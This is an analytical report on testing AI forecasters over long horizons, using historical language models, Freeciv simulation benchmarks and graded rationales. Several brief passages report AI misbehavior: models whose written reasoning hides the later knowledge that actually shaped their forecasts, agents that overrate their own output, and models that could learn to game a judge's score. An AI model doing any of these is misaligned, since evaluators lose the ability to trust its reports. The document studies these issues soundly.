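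Even a little leakage can matter. If leaked facts let a model that would otherwise have a Brier score of 0.20 answer 5% of the questions perfectly, its score improves to 0.19, and good forecasters often differ by no more than that.

Later facts can enter a collection of old text in several ways. A modern edition may carry the date of the original, or an editor may have added an introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI transcription can insert modern facts into old pages. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details, but later volumes of a periodical could still get in because library catalogs often date it by its first issue. Their model had a 1913 cutoff but could date the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, probably because the training text included later volumes of a series on mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier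 version could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which they traced to a congressional journal that began in 1789.

Dates mentioned in a text are also an unreliable guide to when it was written. Kocur found an encyclopedia that seemed to mention 1989, but the scanning software had misread 1289. Other documents really did mention later years, including a 1908 loan with repayments until 1968 and a comic story from 1905 set in 1953. A filter that removed every mention of a later year would also delete what people at the time wrote about the future, which a forecaster should be able to read.

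To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, covering 1700 to 2025. They dropped events whose descriptions contained a year and events that a modern model couldn't date and explain, which left 1,744. They then asked each historical model to describe and date each event. A strict grade required the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question, while a lenient grade required only the detail.

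| Chat version | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, lenient | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The low figures after the cutoff are only weak evidence against leakage, because the models also failed to recall most events from before it. Dividing the lenient rate after the cutoff by the rate before it roughly estimates the share of later events that may have leaked, which is 1.7% for Talkie and 3.0% for TypewriterLM. These estimates could be too high because of lucky guesses, or too low because a stray document probably mentions an event only briefly. The test can also miss known leaks. Talkie's strict score was zero, although it had correctly dated the New Deal to 1933 in an earlier run.

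Training a model to hold a conversation can also leak later information into it. Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to judge Talkie's answers and to chat with it during this training, and admit that this shaped its behavior. Luo and colleagues instead took their training answers from old documents. Apart from common function words, every word in an answer had to appear in the source passage. An evaluator can avoid the problem by testing the model before it receives conversational training, since it can already give probabilities for "yes" and "no".

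### How well the models represent their own time

A backtest from 1930 also assumes that the model has a reasonable picture of 1930. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues) tested this in September 2026 with 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. For example, a model might have to supply a missing phrase or answer as an Indian historian would have in 1922.

The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the authentic answer compared with false or anachronistic ones. Talkie did best, with a Brier score of 0.157, while a model with the same design but trained on the modern web scored 0.163. On missing phrases and sentences, Talkie gave the highest probability to the authentic answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the modern model.

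The ranking reversed when the models had to write their own answers. On questions of knowledge and inference, Talkie's chat version scored 22.6 out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1. Talkie's prose also sounded about 13 years too modern for the requested date, compared with four years for GPT-6 Astra. These results are a good reason to take Talkie's forecasts from its probabilities rather than its written answers.

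Talkie also does not always answer from the standpoint of 1930. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen shows that the style of a prompt can shift it between periods. One capitalized noun was enough to produce a Victorian-sounding poem. Most of TypewriterLM's training text dates from 1800 to 1900, so its picture of the world may be decades older than its 1913 cutoff.

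A model can lack recent facts even when its cutoff is correct. ChronoGPT's 2009 version named George W. Bush as the president who took office that year, and so did every version from 2015 on. Before asking a model with a 1930 cutoff about 1960, an evaluator should check that it knows the situation in 1930. If it doesn't, the prompt could include a page from a yearbook of the time rather than a summary written today, which might emphasize whatever turned out to matter.

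Evans points out that the archive itself has this bias, because people keep the documents that later generations care about. Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that published writing also overrepresents educated and powerful people. A backtest could therefore overstate a model's skill on subjects that became important and provide little evidence of its skill on subjects few people wrote about.

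### What a result would show

A poor result would be weak evidence about current models, because Talkie does worse than its modern twin on tests of knowledge. Leaving out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 only halves the gap. Bad transcription is part of the reason. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, models trained on conventionally scanned text reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. In April they hoped to release a GPT-3-level model that summer, and thought they could collect over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT.

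A good result would be more informative, but there are few independent historical tests. Many outcomes between 1930 and 1960 depended on the Depression, the Second World War and the end of the European empires. If an evaluator compares two forecasting methods on 1,000 questions from those years, and the differences between their scores have a correlation of 0.1 between any two questions, the comparison is only about as informative as one using 10 independent questions (1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.1) ≈ 10).

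Other models would add a few more periods: the earliest and latest versions of Ranke-4B could forecast 1913–1943 and 1946–1976, and the first ChronoGPT could forecast from 1999 to the present. With 1,000 questions from each, the evaluator would have the equivalent of about 30 independent questions. If the score differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the earlier calculation for short records, the smallest gap the test could reliably detect is 2.80 × 0.2/√30, or about 0.10. A useless method would show a gap that large, but the difference between two good methods would be too small to detect.

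The three periods also involve different models, so a success would support the forecasting method more than any particular model. If asking for a base rate first, or averaging many answers, improved 30-year forecasts in all three periods, an evaluator would have a reason to try the same method on a question about 2045. This wouldn't show that a current model's 35% forecasts are well calibrated, and some methods that help a small, erratic model may not help a better one.

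Historical models could also show whether the planner's other substitutes work. An evaluator could train models of several sizes on text up to 1930, rank them by their scores on questions about 1931, and check whether the ranking holds for questions about 1960. The evaluator could also rank them by coherence tests or milestone questions and make the same check. Few other experiments could compare short-range scores with outcomes about thirty years later without having to wait for them.

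A backtest would still miss some surprises, because it can cover only the possibilities that people could describe at the time, or that an evaluator can describe in their language without giving away the answer. Nobody in 1930 could have written a sensible question about nuclear proliferation, for example, since physicists didn't discover fission until 1938.

### Studying mimicry with old opinions

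A historical model's training text contains the expert opinion of its day, including opinions that turned out to be wrong. The model's builders can search the whole text for these opinions, whereas outsiders can rarely tell which opinions a commercial model was trained on. Wise's collection of American technological predictions from 1890 to 1940 would supply further examples, provided the evaluator used only those made before the cutoff.

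The evaluator could then ask the model about the same developments and test whether accounting for its disagreements with the experts improves on their forecasts, as in the regression for modern models. With a model trained only on old text, the questions could take thirty years to resolve and could include some that experts got wrong for decades.

A more direct experiment would remove the experts' predictions from the training text and train the model again. This would be very expensive with a frontier model, but Kocur trained a series of small ones, the largest with 349 million parameters, for about $104. If the forecasts moved away from the experts' view without their predictions, the original model had probably been relying on them. The removed passages might also have contained useful evidence, so a third model should be trained with the predictions left in and an equal amount of factual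 writing on the same subjects taken out. If its forecasts moved just as far, the change could not be attributed to the experts' opinions.

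## Testing long-range skill in simulated worlds

Even excellent historical models would provide few independent tests. In a simulated world, an evaluator can produce as many histories as her computing budget allows and see how each one ends without waiting years. No model can have read about the outcomes, because they don't exist until the simulation runs. But a model that is good at forecasting the simulation could still be poor at forecasting anything else.

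### Climate models that predict themselves

Climate scientists have faced this difficulty since the 1990s. In a perfect-model experiment, they run one climate model many times from nearly identical starting conditions, treat one run as reality and use the others to predict it. Because the forecasting model is an exact copy of the world it forecasts, its errors come only from the small initial differences, which grow until the runs are no more alike than runs from unrelated starting points. Griffies and Bryan used experiments of this type in *Predictability of North Atlantic Multidecadal Climate Variability* and concluded that the North Atlantic's climate may be predictable a decade or more ahead. *Climate predictability on interannual to decadal time scales* presents its own perfect-model result as an estimate of the upper limit of predictability.

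Garfinkel, Knight and colleagues (2024), in *Development of the signal-to-noise paradox in subseasonal forecasting models*, distinguish two kinds of skill. They measure "perfect" skill by leaving out one model run, averaging the others and correlating that average with the omitted run over many start dates. They repeat this for every run and take the mean correlation. They measure "actual" skill by correlating the average of the runs with observations. Researchers commonly assumed that actual skill had to be lower, since no model copies the real atmosphere exactly.

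A climate model can predict reality better than it predicts its own runs. In an invented example, suppose a predictable influence, such as ocean temperature, accounts for 36% of the variance in real winter winds. The model's winds vary just as much overall but respond to the ocean only half as strongly, so the ocean accounts for a quarter as much of their variance, or 9%. Averaging many runs removes the random part and leaves the ocean's influence at half strength. That average has a correlation of √0.09 = 0.3 with a single model run, but √0.36 = 0.6 with the real winds, because correlation doesn't depend on the size of the predicted variations. Climate scientists call this the signal-to-noise paradox.

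Garfinkel and colleagues looked for the paradox in seven forecasting systems. After about 25 days, six of them predicted real high-altitude winds over the North Atlantic better than they predicted the winds in their own runs. The paradox did not appear in the first two weeks, so a short-range test would not have detected it.

Researchers still dispute how common the paradox is. *Impact of hindcast length on estimates of seasonal climate predictability* found it in some of the 20-year samples of North Atlantic winters but in none of the 40-year ones. *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts* (Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few extreme winters dominate the estimates and that a decade of debate has not settled the cause. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (Bröcker and Bach, 2025) replaced the correlations with scores such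 as the CRPS and found the evidence for the paradox in North Atlantic winters less conclusive.

The wind example shows that real skill can exceed a perfect-model score, even if the observed cases turn out to be flukes. The score can also overstate real skill. The study of 20- and 40-year samples found that individual models' forecasts for the tropics varied too little, which makes the model world look more predictable than the real one.

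### A strategy game frozen at turn 60

The game in which Merrill and colleagues saw the ranking of models reverse at long range comes from *ForecastBench-Sim*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026. The benchmark works as follows:

1. Computer-controlled civilizations play the game, an open-source program called Freeciv.
2. The researchers freeze the game at turn 60 and write a report on it. One such report has about 300 lines of tables, histories and events, plus six maps.
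3. A model reads the report and answers questions about seven later dates, 30 turns apart, from turn 90 to turn 270. Across 11 worlds there are 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 that ask for five percentiles of a number.
4. The game continues to the end, out of the model's sight, and the researchers score the answers with the Brier score or the CRPS.

In one world, the Komi have 19 cities at turn 60, and two of their four rivals have lost all their territory. One question is whether the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240, and a matching question is how many they will have. The model can extrapolate from how fast the Komi have founded cities, but it also has to account for the chance that they will run out of land or lose a war.

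Models might fail such questions because they misread the tables, so the researchers added 727 questions whose answers were already in the reports. The nine models in the main comparison made almost no errors on these. On the real forecasts, their average CRPS (scaled to the range of each quantity) rose from 0.134 at 30 turns to 0.639 at 210. The table gives their average Brier scores at three horizons. It also shows how closely the ranking of about 30 models on the game's yes-or-no questions matched two other rankings.

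| Turns ahead | Average Brier score | Rank correlation with ForecastBench | Rank correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.205 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 150 | 0.287 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 210 | 0.264 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

At 150 and 210 turns, the average model did worse than always answering 50%. At those distances, a model can move up the ranking just by making more cautious forecasts. People may find the game hard too. Ten participants in a pilot answered 24 numerical questions, and their average forecast did no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible ranges.

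Over all seven horizons, the rank correlation with real-world ForecastBench scores was 0.43 (p = 0.018). This is some evidence that the game measures a relevant skill, but general capability had a slightly higher correlation with the game scores (0.48) and a much higher one with ForecastBench (0.68). Holding capability constant reduces the correlation between the game and ForecastBench to about

(0.43 − 0.48 × 0.68) / √[(1 − 0.48²)(1 − 0.68²)] ≈ 0.16,

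which 30 models can't distinguish from zero. The figure is rough because the three correlations come from slightly different sets of models.

The researchers also edited some of the saved games, switching a civilization's government to a republic or giving it 500 gold, and let the altered games continue. Telling a model about the edit moved its forecasts closer to what then happened, for all nine models and both kinds of edit. In a separate check on Claude Opus 4.5, a condition that changed nothing left the Brier score almost the same (0.165 against 0.169), while the switch to a republic raised it to 0.360. The researchers take this as a sign that the model was responding to the edit and not to the word "if". But 0.360 is much worse than the score from always answering 50%, so the model understood the effects of the edit poorly.

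### What 475 worlds add

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, built a larger test on the same game. They generated 475 worlds with 3 to 10 civilizations each and stopped each one at four points. In the standard game, rulers' personalities had little effect and wars rarely ended, so they first changed the program to make personality matter and ceasefires possible. Their questions have three levels:

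- **Forecasting.** The model predicts quantities such as treasury and army size, 60 to 300 turns ahead, and the chances of events such as the capture of a city.
- **Hidden state.** It infers what the reports leave out, such as which rulers are more aggressive or how frequent disasters are.
- **Interventions.** It predicts how an edit, such as destroying cities or changing a ruler's personality, will alter later quantities.

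Each score has a floor and a ceiling. For quantities, the floor is a simple extrapolation of the latest trend. The ceiling is an estimate of how well a forecaster could do if it knew everything about the game except future random events. Li and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools and a manual, based on the game's rules and 447 other worlds, to see how much expert knowledge would help. The overall index runs from 0 at the floor to 100 at the ceiling and averages three settings: a full view of the world, one civilization's view, and worlds with different rules. The other columns cover only the first setting.

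| | Quantities (0 = trend) | Ranking personalities (0.50 = guessing) | Direction of an edit's effect (0.50 = guessing) | Size of an edit's effect (0 = predicting none) | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.25 | 19.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.61 | −0.35 | 21.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.65 | −0.08 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.63 | −0.60 | 27.7 |
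| gpt-oss-120b | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.65 | −3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 51.2 |
| Ceiling | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 100 |

Two of the ceilings are too high for a fair comparison. The 0.66 and 0.92 apply only to clear differences in personality and to effects larger than the random variation, but the models had to answer the harder cases as well. For all cases, Li and colleagues estimate about 0.59 and 0.71. (The assisted model's 0.76 is above the second figure, so these estimates are rough.)

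The models had even more room for improvement on yes-or-no events, the form of the planner's question. They received the base rate for most of these events. The best model improved on the reference forecasts' Brier score by 0.025, out of a possible improvement of about 0.108.

### Good trends, poor predictions of effects

GLM-5.3 forecast quantities best of the eleven models, but it ranked personalities no better than chance and predicted the direction of an edit's effect correctly only 57% of the time. Across all eleven models, the rank correlation between the quantity score and the direction score is only about 0.27. Unlike extending a trend, predicting the effect of an edit requires some idea of what drives the trend.

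The size of the effects gave the models even more trouble. The score is

1 − (sum of |predicted effect − actual effect|) / (sum of |actual effects|).

Suppose a more aggressive ruler adds 10 military units and the model predicts an increase of 25. The model scores 1 − 15/10 = −0.5, while a prediction of no effect would score 0. All eleven models scored below 0 when they had a full view of the world.

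The models overreacted to edits. Li and colleagues paired each real edit with a placebo, an edit of the same type that should hardly matter. GPT-5.6 Sol changed its forecasts by the same average amount after both. Even when models got the direction right, 17% to 35% of their predictions were more than twice the actual effect. When given the manual and tools, GPT-5.6 Sol mostly ignored the placebos and was the only entry to score above 0, so the errors were not just due to random variation in the game.

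Models that forecast quantities well tended to make smaller errors in effect size (a rank correlation of about 0.75). This may be partly because they changed their forecasts less after any edit, which brings the score closer to 0 whether or not they can predict the edit's effects.

The planner may want to know how much a security guarantee would lower the chance of a nuclear test. The game results give her a reason to test the model's answers to such questions separately, even if its forecasting record is excellent. She could start with a placebo of her own, such as a minor wording change in an existing treaty, and see whether the model's forecast moves as much as it does for the guarantee.

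Li and colleagues also tested whether the models gave useful advice to an agent playing the game. Plans based on advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored 1.40 and 1.28 points higher than the agent's own revised plans. Kimi K3's advice made the plans 0.66 points worse, although Kimi was the best forecaster of the three. Because the test included only four advisers, this is at most weak evidence that understanding causes helps more than extending trends.

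### Correlations that rest on four to six models

Li and colleagues compared their overall index with four real-world rankings and found correlations of 0.79 to 0.95. The last column of the table gives approximate intervals for these correlations, calculated from the number of models using Fisher's formula.

| Real-world ranking | Models in common | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
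| ForecastBench, main | 4 | 0.86–0.88 | −0.56 to 1.00 |
| ForecastBench, preliminary | 5 | 0.93 | 0.27 to 1.00 |
| Metaculus FutureEval | 5 | 0.95 | 0.45 to 1.00 |
| Prophet Arena | 6 | 0.79 | −0.07 to 0.98 |

With four models, no correlation could be statistically significant, because even a perfect match in order would happen by chance too often. The correlation of 0.95 mostly reflects the gap between two weak models and three strong ones. A test that pooled all four rankings gave a correlation of 0.73 (p = 0.009), but it covered only ten different models.

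Li and colleagues argue that their index measures forecasting in particular, because it correlates more closely with these rankings than with a general capability index from the firm Artificial Analysis (0.76). However, among models with both scores, the capability index predicted three of the four real rankings better than the game did, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 compared with 0.86 to 0.95. The exception was Prophet Arena, where only three models had both scores. A planner choosing among these models would have done at least as well by using the capability index.

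### Comparing a forecast with a frequency

An evaluator can restart a simulated world many times with different random numbers, which no real-world test allows. If an event happens in 20 of 100 reruns, its chance was about 20%, and the evaluator can compare the forecast with that figure instead of with a single yes or no.

Suppose a forecaster says p, the true chance is q, and the event happens in a fraction f of N reruns. The expected squared difference is

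E[(p − f)²] = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)/N.

The first term is the forecaster's error and the second is luck. For a forecast of 35% and a true chance of 20%, the error term is 0.0225. With one run, luck adds 0.16 and mostly hides the error. With 100 reruns, luck adds only 0.0016. The frequency across reruns is therefore a stand-in of the kind Holzmann and Klar describe, right on average and much less noisy than a single outcome. About 70 reruns would give an evaluator an 80% chance of showing that this forecast was wrong.

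Reruns help most with rare events. In Sempere's example, a forecaster who always says 0% has a good chance of outscoring one who correctly says 2%, even after fifty years of real outcomes. In 1,000 reruns the event would happen about 20 times, and the forecaster who said 2% would almost certainly score better.

An evaluator could also use simulated worlds to test the links between milestones and late outcomes. She could count how often a civilization attacks by turn 270 (L) in reruns where it broke a treaty by turn 90 (M), and how often it attacks in reruns where it didn't. These counts would let her estimate P(L | M) and P(L | not M) directly. She can't do this for the expulsion of nuclear inspectors because so few countries have expelled them.

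So far, researchers have made little use of this advantage. *ForecastBench-Sim* mentions scoring against reruns only as a future extension. Li and colleagues collected nine reruns at each of 92 points to estimate the ceiling for forecasts. This is another perfect-model experiment, and its ceiling of 0.68 for quantities describes the predictability of Freeciv, not of world politics. Nine reruns are also too few to judge a single forecast, since luck would still add about 0.018 in the example.

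Reloading a saved game can change what happens next. Li and colleagues found that reloading made the computer players reconsider their governments, so governments changed in a different pattern in the reruns than in the original game. Edits can also change the random numbers that follow, so the difference between one edited run and one unedited run is partly luck. Averaging many runs of each would measure the edit's effect much more precisely.

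### From Freeciv to 2045

These benchmarks partly measure knowledge of one game. Li and colleagues let the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next study records of three other Freeciv games and write itself notes. With the notes, its quantity score rose from 0.27 to 0.35, almost as high as the best model's. A general introduction to the rules did not help. If a few pages of notes about Freeciv can produce that much improvement, a difference of the same size between two models is weak evidence of which would forecast better elsewhere.

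The game's rules also stay fixed for hundreds of turns, whereas by 2045 countries may have signed new treaties or invented cheaper ways to enrich uranium. Li and colleagues partly tested this by changing the rules, map sizes and difficulty between worlds. Claude Opus 5 forecast quantities equally well in these worlds, while Gemma 4 31B fell from 0.21 to 0.13. But every world used the same game program, and the civilizations followed scripts, so they couldn't react to forecasts or invent strategies that the programmers left out.

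Nobody has published a forecast of how many cities the Komi will have, so a model can't score well in these worlds by repeating the experts. This removes the main weakness of expert panels and reciprocal scoring. For the same reason, a high score is no evidence that the model would depart from a mistaken consensus about proliferation. An evaluator could test that by adding invented expert forecasts to the world report, some accurate and some badly wrong. She could then measure how much each model gained or lost by following the experts, because rerunning the simulation would give her the true probabilities.

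Replaying real events avoids the artificial rules of a simulated world but can't test long-range forecasts. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) released news articles to models day by day and asked 330 questions about the first three months of 2026. They regard games and other designed simulations as imperfect proxies for how societies change. But their method can cover only the period between the models' knowledge cutoffs and the latest available news, which was about three months in their test.

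The real-world rankings that support the two game benchmarks are also based mostly on short-range forecasts. At best, the correlations show that models good at the game are good at forecasting the next few weeks or months, and in *ForecastBench-Sim* the correlation was strongest at the game's shortest horizon. No one has compared 210-turn forecasts with real forecasts several years ahead, and there is no obvious way to convert turns into years. The first comparison could come soon after mid-2027, when ForecastBench's three-year questions begin to resolve. An evaluator could run the models that answered those questions in 2024 on the game and check whether their long-range game scores predict the three-year results better than their short-range game scores do.

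## Grading the written reasoning behind a forecast

If a model gives a 35% chance that another country will test a nuclear weapon by 2045, the planner can ask it to explain the number and grade that explanation, or rationale, the same day. The grade applies to the question she cares about. The model's record on resolved questions covers other forecasts, and she would have to wait for a milestone or a later panel. But the grade is useful only if forecasts with better rationales tend to be more accurate, and nearly all the evidence for that comes from human forecasters.

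### Sixty patterns in human rationales

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used data from the US intelligence tournament of 2011–2015 in which the superforecasters made their name. They worked in five steps:

1. They described sixty reasoning patterns and predicted how each would relate to accuracy. "Statistical reasoning", which includes using base rates, should go with better forecasts. "Simplification bias", which means reducing a complex situation to one simple story, should go with worse ones.
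2. They took each forecaster's first rationale on each yes-or-no question, if it had at least ten words. This gave them 55,463 rationales.
3. GPT-4o read the question, the forecast and the rationale, and scored every pattern as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). The whole job cost about $400.
4. A regression that drops predictors of little value combined the scores into one grade. The researchers fitted the weights on some rationales and used them to grade others.
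5. They correlated the grades with accuracy. For a single forecast, accuracy was the Brier score of the recent crowd median minus the forecaster's own, so a positive number means the forecaster beat the crowd. For a person, it was their average standing among all forecasters over a season.

They call the patterns explanation quality markers. The table gives the correlation between accuracy and the marker grade, along with several alternatives.

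| Data | Measure | Per forecast | Per forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 55,463 rationales | Markers | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| | Older text methods | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Forecasters active in two successive seasons | Markers | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| | Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Rationales that other participants had rated | Markers | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| | Human ratings | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Separate study, 2025 | Markers | 0.16 | 0.46 |
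| | Human ratings | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The older methods mostly count words of different kinds or measure how complex the writing is. Unlike them, GPT-4o may have had the advantage of knowing how questions from 2011 to 2015 turned out. The 2025 study removes that advantage because its questions resolved almost two years after GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff. The researchers applied the weights from the old tournament unchanged, and the correlations were only slightly lower.

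People who rated the same rationales tended to favor longer ones. In the tournament, their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count, although length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of individual forecasts. They also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, the strongest warning sign in the data. But the comparison was unequal, because the raters saw only the text, while GPT-4o was also given the probability. Whether the probability fits the text had the largest positive weight in the marker grade, and the raters had no way to judge that. In the 2025 study, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the markers did.

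### The practical value of a correlation of 0.19

A correlation of 0.19 means that the grade accounts for 0.19², or about 3.6%, of the variance in accuracy. If grades and accuracy both followed bell curves, the better-graded of two forecasts would be the more accurate one with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the correlation. That gives 56% for a correlation of 0.19, compared with 67% for 0.51.

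Luck keeps the first figure low for any measure. A sound forecast of 10% scores badly when the event happens, and even a forecaster's accuracy in the previous season correlated at only 0.13 with the accuracy of a single forecast. Averaging over many questions removes much of the luck, which is the main reason the figures per forecaster are higher. The planner has one question about 2045, so for her the grade alone is barely better than a coin toss.

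The grade is more useful for finding bad forecasts than good ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by grade. On average, the lowest group's Brier score was 0.13 worse than the crowd's, and the third-lowest group's was 0.04 worse. Scores differed by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. The average forecast was 0.04 worse than the crowd, so discarding the lowest ninth would improve the average by (0.13 − 0.04)/8, or about 0.01. It would help less if the planner was going to take a median, which already limits the influence of poor forecasts. When the researchers kept only the best-graded of the first thirty forecasts on a question, the median hardly improved.

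Past accuracy is clearly better for ranking people than the markers in their written reasoning (0.70 against 0.55). The markers are most useful when someone has no track record, as is common with human experts. A machine forecaster can build a short-range record within months, so the planner would seldom need to rank models by their prose.

### Whether the result carries over to machines

Good rationales take people time to write. Half of the tournament's rationales had 35 words or fewer, and only 19% contained any statistical reasoning. Someone who looked up a base rate had probably thought harder about the question in other ways too. A model can easily supply a base rate, a counterargument and a list of sources for every question, whether or not they influenced its answer. In the upper two-thirds of the human scale, grades barely distinguish one forecast from another. If nearly all of a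 model's rationales would fall in that range, the markers would be little help in deciding which of its forecasts to trust.

A result from the Prophet Arena benchmark suggests that better-organized text need not come with a better forecast. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* compares twelve models' ordinary forecasts with those they made when the prompt also asked for a structured account of their reasoning. It reports no significant difference for any model, and every change in Brier score was smaller than 0.02.

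The same researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the structured accounts from 1 to 5 on five points:

- choice of sources
- evidence taken from them
- how well the account combines and weighs that evidence
- how well the final probability follows from the reasoning
- recognition of uncertainty and counterarguments

To check Claude's grades, people scored 170 accounts without knowing which model had written each one or what grade Claude had given it. Their scores differed from Claude's by an average of 0.42 points, and more than 94% were within one point. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the average grades for most models were between 3 and 4. Two graders who each gave a 4 to a random 70% of the accounts and a 3 to the rest would also differ by 0.42 points on average, and never by more than one. A correlation between the human and machine grades would have been a better test, but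 the researchers report only the differences.

Models with better grades tended to forecast better. Across eleven entries, the rank correlation between average grade and Brier score on the full benchmark is about 0.89, or 0.74 without the three weakest writers. However, three of the entries are GPT-5 at different levels of effort, and more capable models are likely to be better at both writing and forecasting. The correlation therefore does little to help the planner decide which of one model's forecasts to believe.

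In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) come closer to that question by comparing correct and incorrect forecasts. They gave six models resolved questions and, in some versions of the test, had them diagram the events that would lead to the outcome. Another system then used later news to reconstruct what actually led to it, and picked the five most important events. The table shows how many of these events the models' diagrams included, and how many of the models' sources also appeared in the reconstruction.

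| Version of the test | Forecast | Important events included | Sources also in the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram, no search | Correct | 5.1% | |
| | Incorrect | 4.7% | |
| Search, no diagram | Correct | | 63.7% |
| | Incorrect | | 61.5% |
| Search and diagram | Correct | 10.8% | 62.6% |
| | Incorrect | 8.0% | 48.0% |

Without search, the causal accounts behind correct and incorrect forecasts were almost equally good. The gap in the last version is larger, but hindsight may have produced part of it. A model that predicts the right outcome naturally names events that lead to it, so its diagram is more likely to match the reconstruction. Human checkers also found factual errors in 23% of the reconstructed events they reviewed. Because the reconstruction requires knowing the outcome, this method cannot grade a forecast about 2045 today. Drawing the diagram did not make the models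 more accurate either. They were right 68.8% of the time with search alone and 64.4% when they also drew one.

Other researchers have used markers to describe how training changes a model's reasoning. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) used a language model to record whether a forecaster's reasoning included base rates or a statistical model, before and after the forecaster was trained on forecasting questions. Counting these markers can show that a model has started to reason in a more approved style. To justify grading single forecasts by them, a researcher would also have to show that the same model is more accurate when the markers are present.

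### Reasons that did not produce the number

*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) warns that a model's written reasoning often doesn't faithfully describe the computation behind its answer. The models told to ignore later events, for example, rarely mentioned the later knowledge that had improved their forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that people also invent reasons afterward, but the human rationales still contained some information about accuracy. So an unfaithful rationale can still be worth grading if the grade predicts accuracy. But the planner can't assume that the rationale lists the forecast's actual causes, or that correcting the stated reasons would correct the forecast.

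A grader can test whether a forecast depends on the reasons given for it. Suppose a model forecasts 35% and its rationale relies mainly on an inspection report about one country. The grader can remove the report and ask for the probability again in a fresh session. If the answer is still 35%, the report probably mattered less than the rationale suggested.

The planner could also test whether grades depend on the forecast or only on the writing by telling the model to write the best case it can for 10%, then for 35%, then for 60%. If all three rationales get similar grades, a high grade for the 35% rationale is no reason to prefer 35% to the other two forecasts.

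### Graders that favor machine writing

The cheapest grader is another language model, but it may overrate machine writing. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which covers freelance work such as floor plans and animations, reports that AI agents tend to overrate their own output. In Prophet Arena, however, Claude Sonnet 4 ranked its own rationales eighth of eleven, close to its rank of seventh by Brier score among the same entries.

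A grader can also start to accept too much work as the models it grades improve. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for these freelance projects and set its pass mark so that it accepted about as much work from older models as human judges did, around 3%. On two newer models it then accepted 17.9% and 18.8% of projects, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order (a correlation of 0.90). Freelance projects are very different from forecasts, but a planner who sets a pass mark using this year's rationales should expect to recheck it against human judgment when new models are released.

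### Why 2045 is harder

The tournament's questions stayed open for weeks or months, and some of the markers suit that timescale. On December 20, 2013, one forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-country talks with North Korea would resume before January 1, 2014, mainly because time was running out. Attention to timing had one of the largest positive weights in the grade for forecasters, and a pattern called "inevitable or impossible" had one of the largest in the grade for single forecasts. Calling an event impossible is fairly safe twelve days before the deadline but much riskier nineteen years before it.

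Under these weights, agreeing with teammates also raised a forecaster's grade. The accuracy measure favors agreement too, because a forecast that copies the crowd median scores 0, while the average forecast scored −0.04. Staying close to others' forecasts is sensible on most questions, but if specialists are wrong about proliferation, a grader that learned these weights may mark down a rationale that explains their mistake and give full marks to a fluent version of their argument. A forecaster that mimics the consensus would then get a good grade for its reasoning as well as a good score from a panel.

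The problem would get worse if developers trained models on the grades. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* proposes rewarding sound reasoning as well as correct outcomes. For instance, experts could compare pairs of rationales, and developers could train a judge model on their preferences. This could help with short-range questions, where real outcomes would still correct the forecasting model. For late-resolving questions, the judge model's score might be the only reward, and the forecasting model would learn to write whatever scores well. If the experts favored long rationales, as the tournament's raters did, it would learn to write long ones.

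### Screening out poor forecasts

The evidence best supports using grades as a screen. If the planner collects twenty forecasts from several models, she can check the few with the lowest grades for specific faults. One might include reasons why a test is very unlikely but put the probability at 35%. Another might count a further test by North Korea, which wouldn't add a new country because North Korea has already tested weapons. She can confirm these mistakes without waiting for 2045 and ask the model to answer again. Among the forecasts that pass, she shouldn't give more weight to those with higher grades, since accuracy differed little across that range in the human data.

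An evaluator should fix the rubric before seeing any rationales, choose a grader from a different developer than the forecasters, and hide the models' names from the grader. Limiting every rationale to the same length would prevent forecasters from impressing human graders simply by writing more. The evaluator should also have the grader score each rationale twice, once with the probability shown and once with it hidden, to learn how much of the grade depends on the text.

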